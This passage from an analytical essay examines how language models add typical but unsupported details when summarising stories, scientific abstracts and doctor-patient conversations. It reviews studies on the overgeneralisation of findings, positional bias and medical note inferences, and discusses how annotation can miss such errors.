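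Another of their examples has two possible explanations. A narrator who says he wants a "small, normal life" meets a girl and thinks she is just like him, adding that she loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life. The addition could be schematic, since couples in stories often want the same things. But GPT-4 may have taken this from the narrator's claim that she is like him, even though his description of her gives it little support and he is unreliable in other ways. In that case, the model relied too much on the text rather than too little. All three models received lower marks for stories with unreliable narrators, although the differences were modest and there were only ten such stories.

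Some additions reflect the type of document more than its subject. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists found that a model sometimes wrongly called its own summary a review or a systematic review. Summaries of medical literature are often systematic reviews, so the label is typical, but it describes a procedure the model had not followed. The specialists expected different errors from human authors, such as writing "inhalation of 100%" and leaving out the oxygen.

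### Why do summaries make research findings broader?

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether they turned a result about particular people into an unquantified statement about a whole category (a generic), put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, a study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats of a certain type, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

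Experts who summarised medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* did not reliably broaden the articles' conclusions. Compared with the experts' summaries, those that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of the same articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies often made them broaden conclusions more. With that instruction, the share of abstracts whose conclusions became broader rose from 48% to 61% for ChatGPT-4o and from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek, though it fell from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire, like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this.

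A weak trace is an unlikely cause because an abstract is short and the model has all of it in its context window. Two other explanations are more plausible. The model may have a schema of medical research, in which treatments generally work and results generally apply to everyone. Or it may have learned a style of stating findings broadly, whatever it would otherwise predict about the treatment.

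The breakdown of the results supports a stylistic explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee count each type of change separately for four older models, with up to three prompts each. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries with overgeneralisations equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. With the simplest prompt, both numbers are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 41 for GPT-4 Turbo. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so tense alone seems to have decided whether a summary counted. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, also points out how specific their definition is. Writing "does not" for "did not" counts as much as leaving out the dose, the duration and the type of patient.

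Some summaries changed the claims as well as the tense. One abstract reported that a vein procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical options left. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", and LLaMA 3.3 described the diabetes drug in almost the same words. Another study found that healthy factors were "associated with" a lower risk of diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice lowers the risk, which presents a correlation as a cause. These additions could come from a schema about treatments and healthy habits. But "safe and effective" is also a stock phrase, and a model could produce it just because it is common.

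Training explains the differences between models more easily than a shared schema does. LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71% of the abstracts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet those of 22%, although both were presumably trained on a lot of medical research. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to overgeneralise from scientists, who often do it too. Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, can lead them to depart from what a document states without saying so.

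*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, came close to measuring the prior for style directly. It asked people and two models how best to report a significant, medium-sized effect of an imaginary treatment called XYZ. They had no document to summarise and could not know anything about XYZ. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people (64%) preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek-V3.1 (56%). An earlier DeepSeek model had often broadened conclusions in its summaries, so a model's stated preference may not reliably predict what it writes.

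The survey also suggests a possible explanation besides style. Both models rated real findings as applying to more people than laypeople thought, and putting a finding in the past tense narrowed the models' ratings less than it narrowed laypeople's. A model that treats "reduced" and "reduces" as nearly equivalent may change one into the other even without a bias toward confident wording.

Results at different temperatures also don't easily fit a simple account based on style. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If the broad wording had usually been the model's most probable choice, removing randomness should have made it more common. At least in these 400 summaries, the broad wording may often have been a likely alternative that the model picked by chance.

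### The middle of long documents

According to *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024), models summarised the beginnings and ends of documents faithfully but neglected the middles, across six sets of documents. Moving important documents to the middle made the summaries less faithful, so the neglect was not only due to middles containing harder material.

This resembles the effect of a weaker trace, although the model still has the passage. The effect of length looks less like fading. Summaries became less faithful as the input grew, but beyond a certain length they became more faithful again because the model summarised mainly the end, which can produce an accurate summary that leaves out most of the document. The writers' ratings of the short stories also showed no reliable decline with length for GPT-4 or Claude, although no story was longer than about 10,000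 tokens.

A lower score for the middle of a document does not show whether the errors there lean toward the typical. One could test this by moving the school board's decision to start in March from the beginning of long minutes to the middle. The model might then write "September", its usual guess, more often, or it might only confuse March more often with other dates in the minutes.

### Additions that a doctor would want

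In medical notes, an addition from general knowledge can be an improvement. Augnito's researchers present a conversation in which a patient with stomach pain says he takes Zestril for his blood pressure. The note lists lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. The patient is also allergic to penicillin, and the doctor orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The note adds that any treatment should avoid penicillin, which the doctor never said. The standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, so the addition could protect the patient.

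*Beyond Literal Summarization* argues that strict checking wrongly counts such additions as hallucinations. A language model that accepted only explicit statements rejected 35.2% of the claims in the notes. When the researchers told it to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and gave it access to medical reference works, it rejected 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The paper concludes that the 35.2% rate mostly reflected the checking method.

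That is clearly right about drug names, and about ordinary paraphrases such as "pain after meals" in medical language. But similar averages do not show that the model and the annotators rejected the same claims. The lenient standard can also let errors through. The paper accepts the note's statement that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress" because it is a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs. The printed conversation contains no vital signs, so the paper justifies a statement about what the doctor observed with another typical detail that nobody reported.

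The smoking history is a more serious example. One pack-year means smoking one pack a day for a year, so "15 pack-year" is right only if the patient smoked a pack a day for those fifteen years, and he did not say how much he smoked. At half a pack a day, the figure would be 7.5. The note appears in the paper as a sample, with no discussion of the pack-year figure.

The dispute is partly about how to record an inference. The patient's symptoms, his daily ibuprofen and his father's ulcers make an ulcer a reasonable suspicion, and the paper defends it as a working diagnosis. But the note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "suspected" or "likely", although the test the doctor ordered had not yet been done. A doctor who reads only the note can't tell that the model supplied the diagnosis. Marking it as suspected would keep the benefit of the model's knowledge without misreporting the conversation.

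Prior knowledge makes such notes more accurate for most patients, for the same reason that it improved the estimates of meeting lengths. But it makes them less accurate for unusual patients, such as the light smoker or the man whose pain turns out to have a rare cause.

### What checking a summary cannot reveal

The pack-years look like a schematic intrusion, but the printed note does not prove it. The model may have filled in a pack a day as the typical rate for a smoker, or it may have attached the only number it had to pack-years because medical notes commonly use that unit. To tell these apart, we would need to know what the model writes about a smoker when it has no conversation to read. The annotation studies did not collect such output, and an error's plausibility does not show that this model would have produced it without the source. The same applies to Peyton the daughter and to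 the shared wish for a simple life.

Correct guesses also go unnoticed, as they would have in Brewer and Treyens's office if it had contained books, and this can distort error rates. Suppose a model fails to use a detail in 20 of 100 documents and writes the typical detail instead. If the typical detail is correct in 17 of those 20, the annotators find only three errors, although the model guessed 20 times. The error rate would then depend as much on how unusual the documents are as on how the model works, and a model that guesses often could appear to use the text reliably if the documents are ordinary.

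Finally, annotators have schemas too. Someone who expects boards to vote may overlook an invented vote but notice an invented fire alarm, so annotators may miss schematic errors more often than other errors. Careful procedures reduce this problem. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two people evaluated each sentence, a tool pointed them to the relevant passages in the document, and the researchers rechecked a label whenever any of five language models gave a different one. But those models may well have learned the same association between boards and votes that produced the error, in which case none of them would flag the invented vote.
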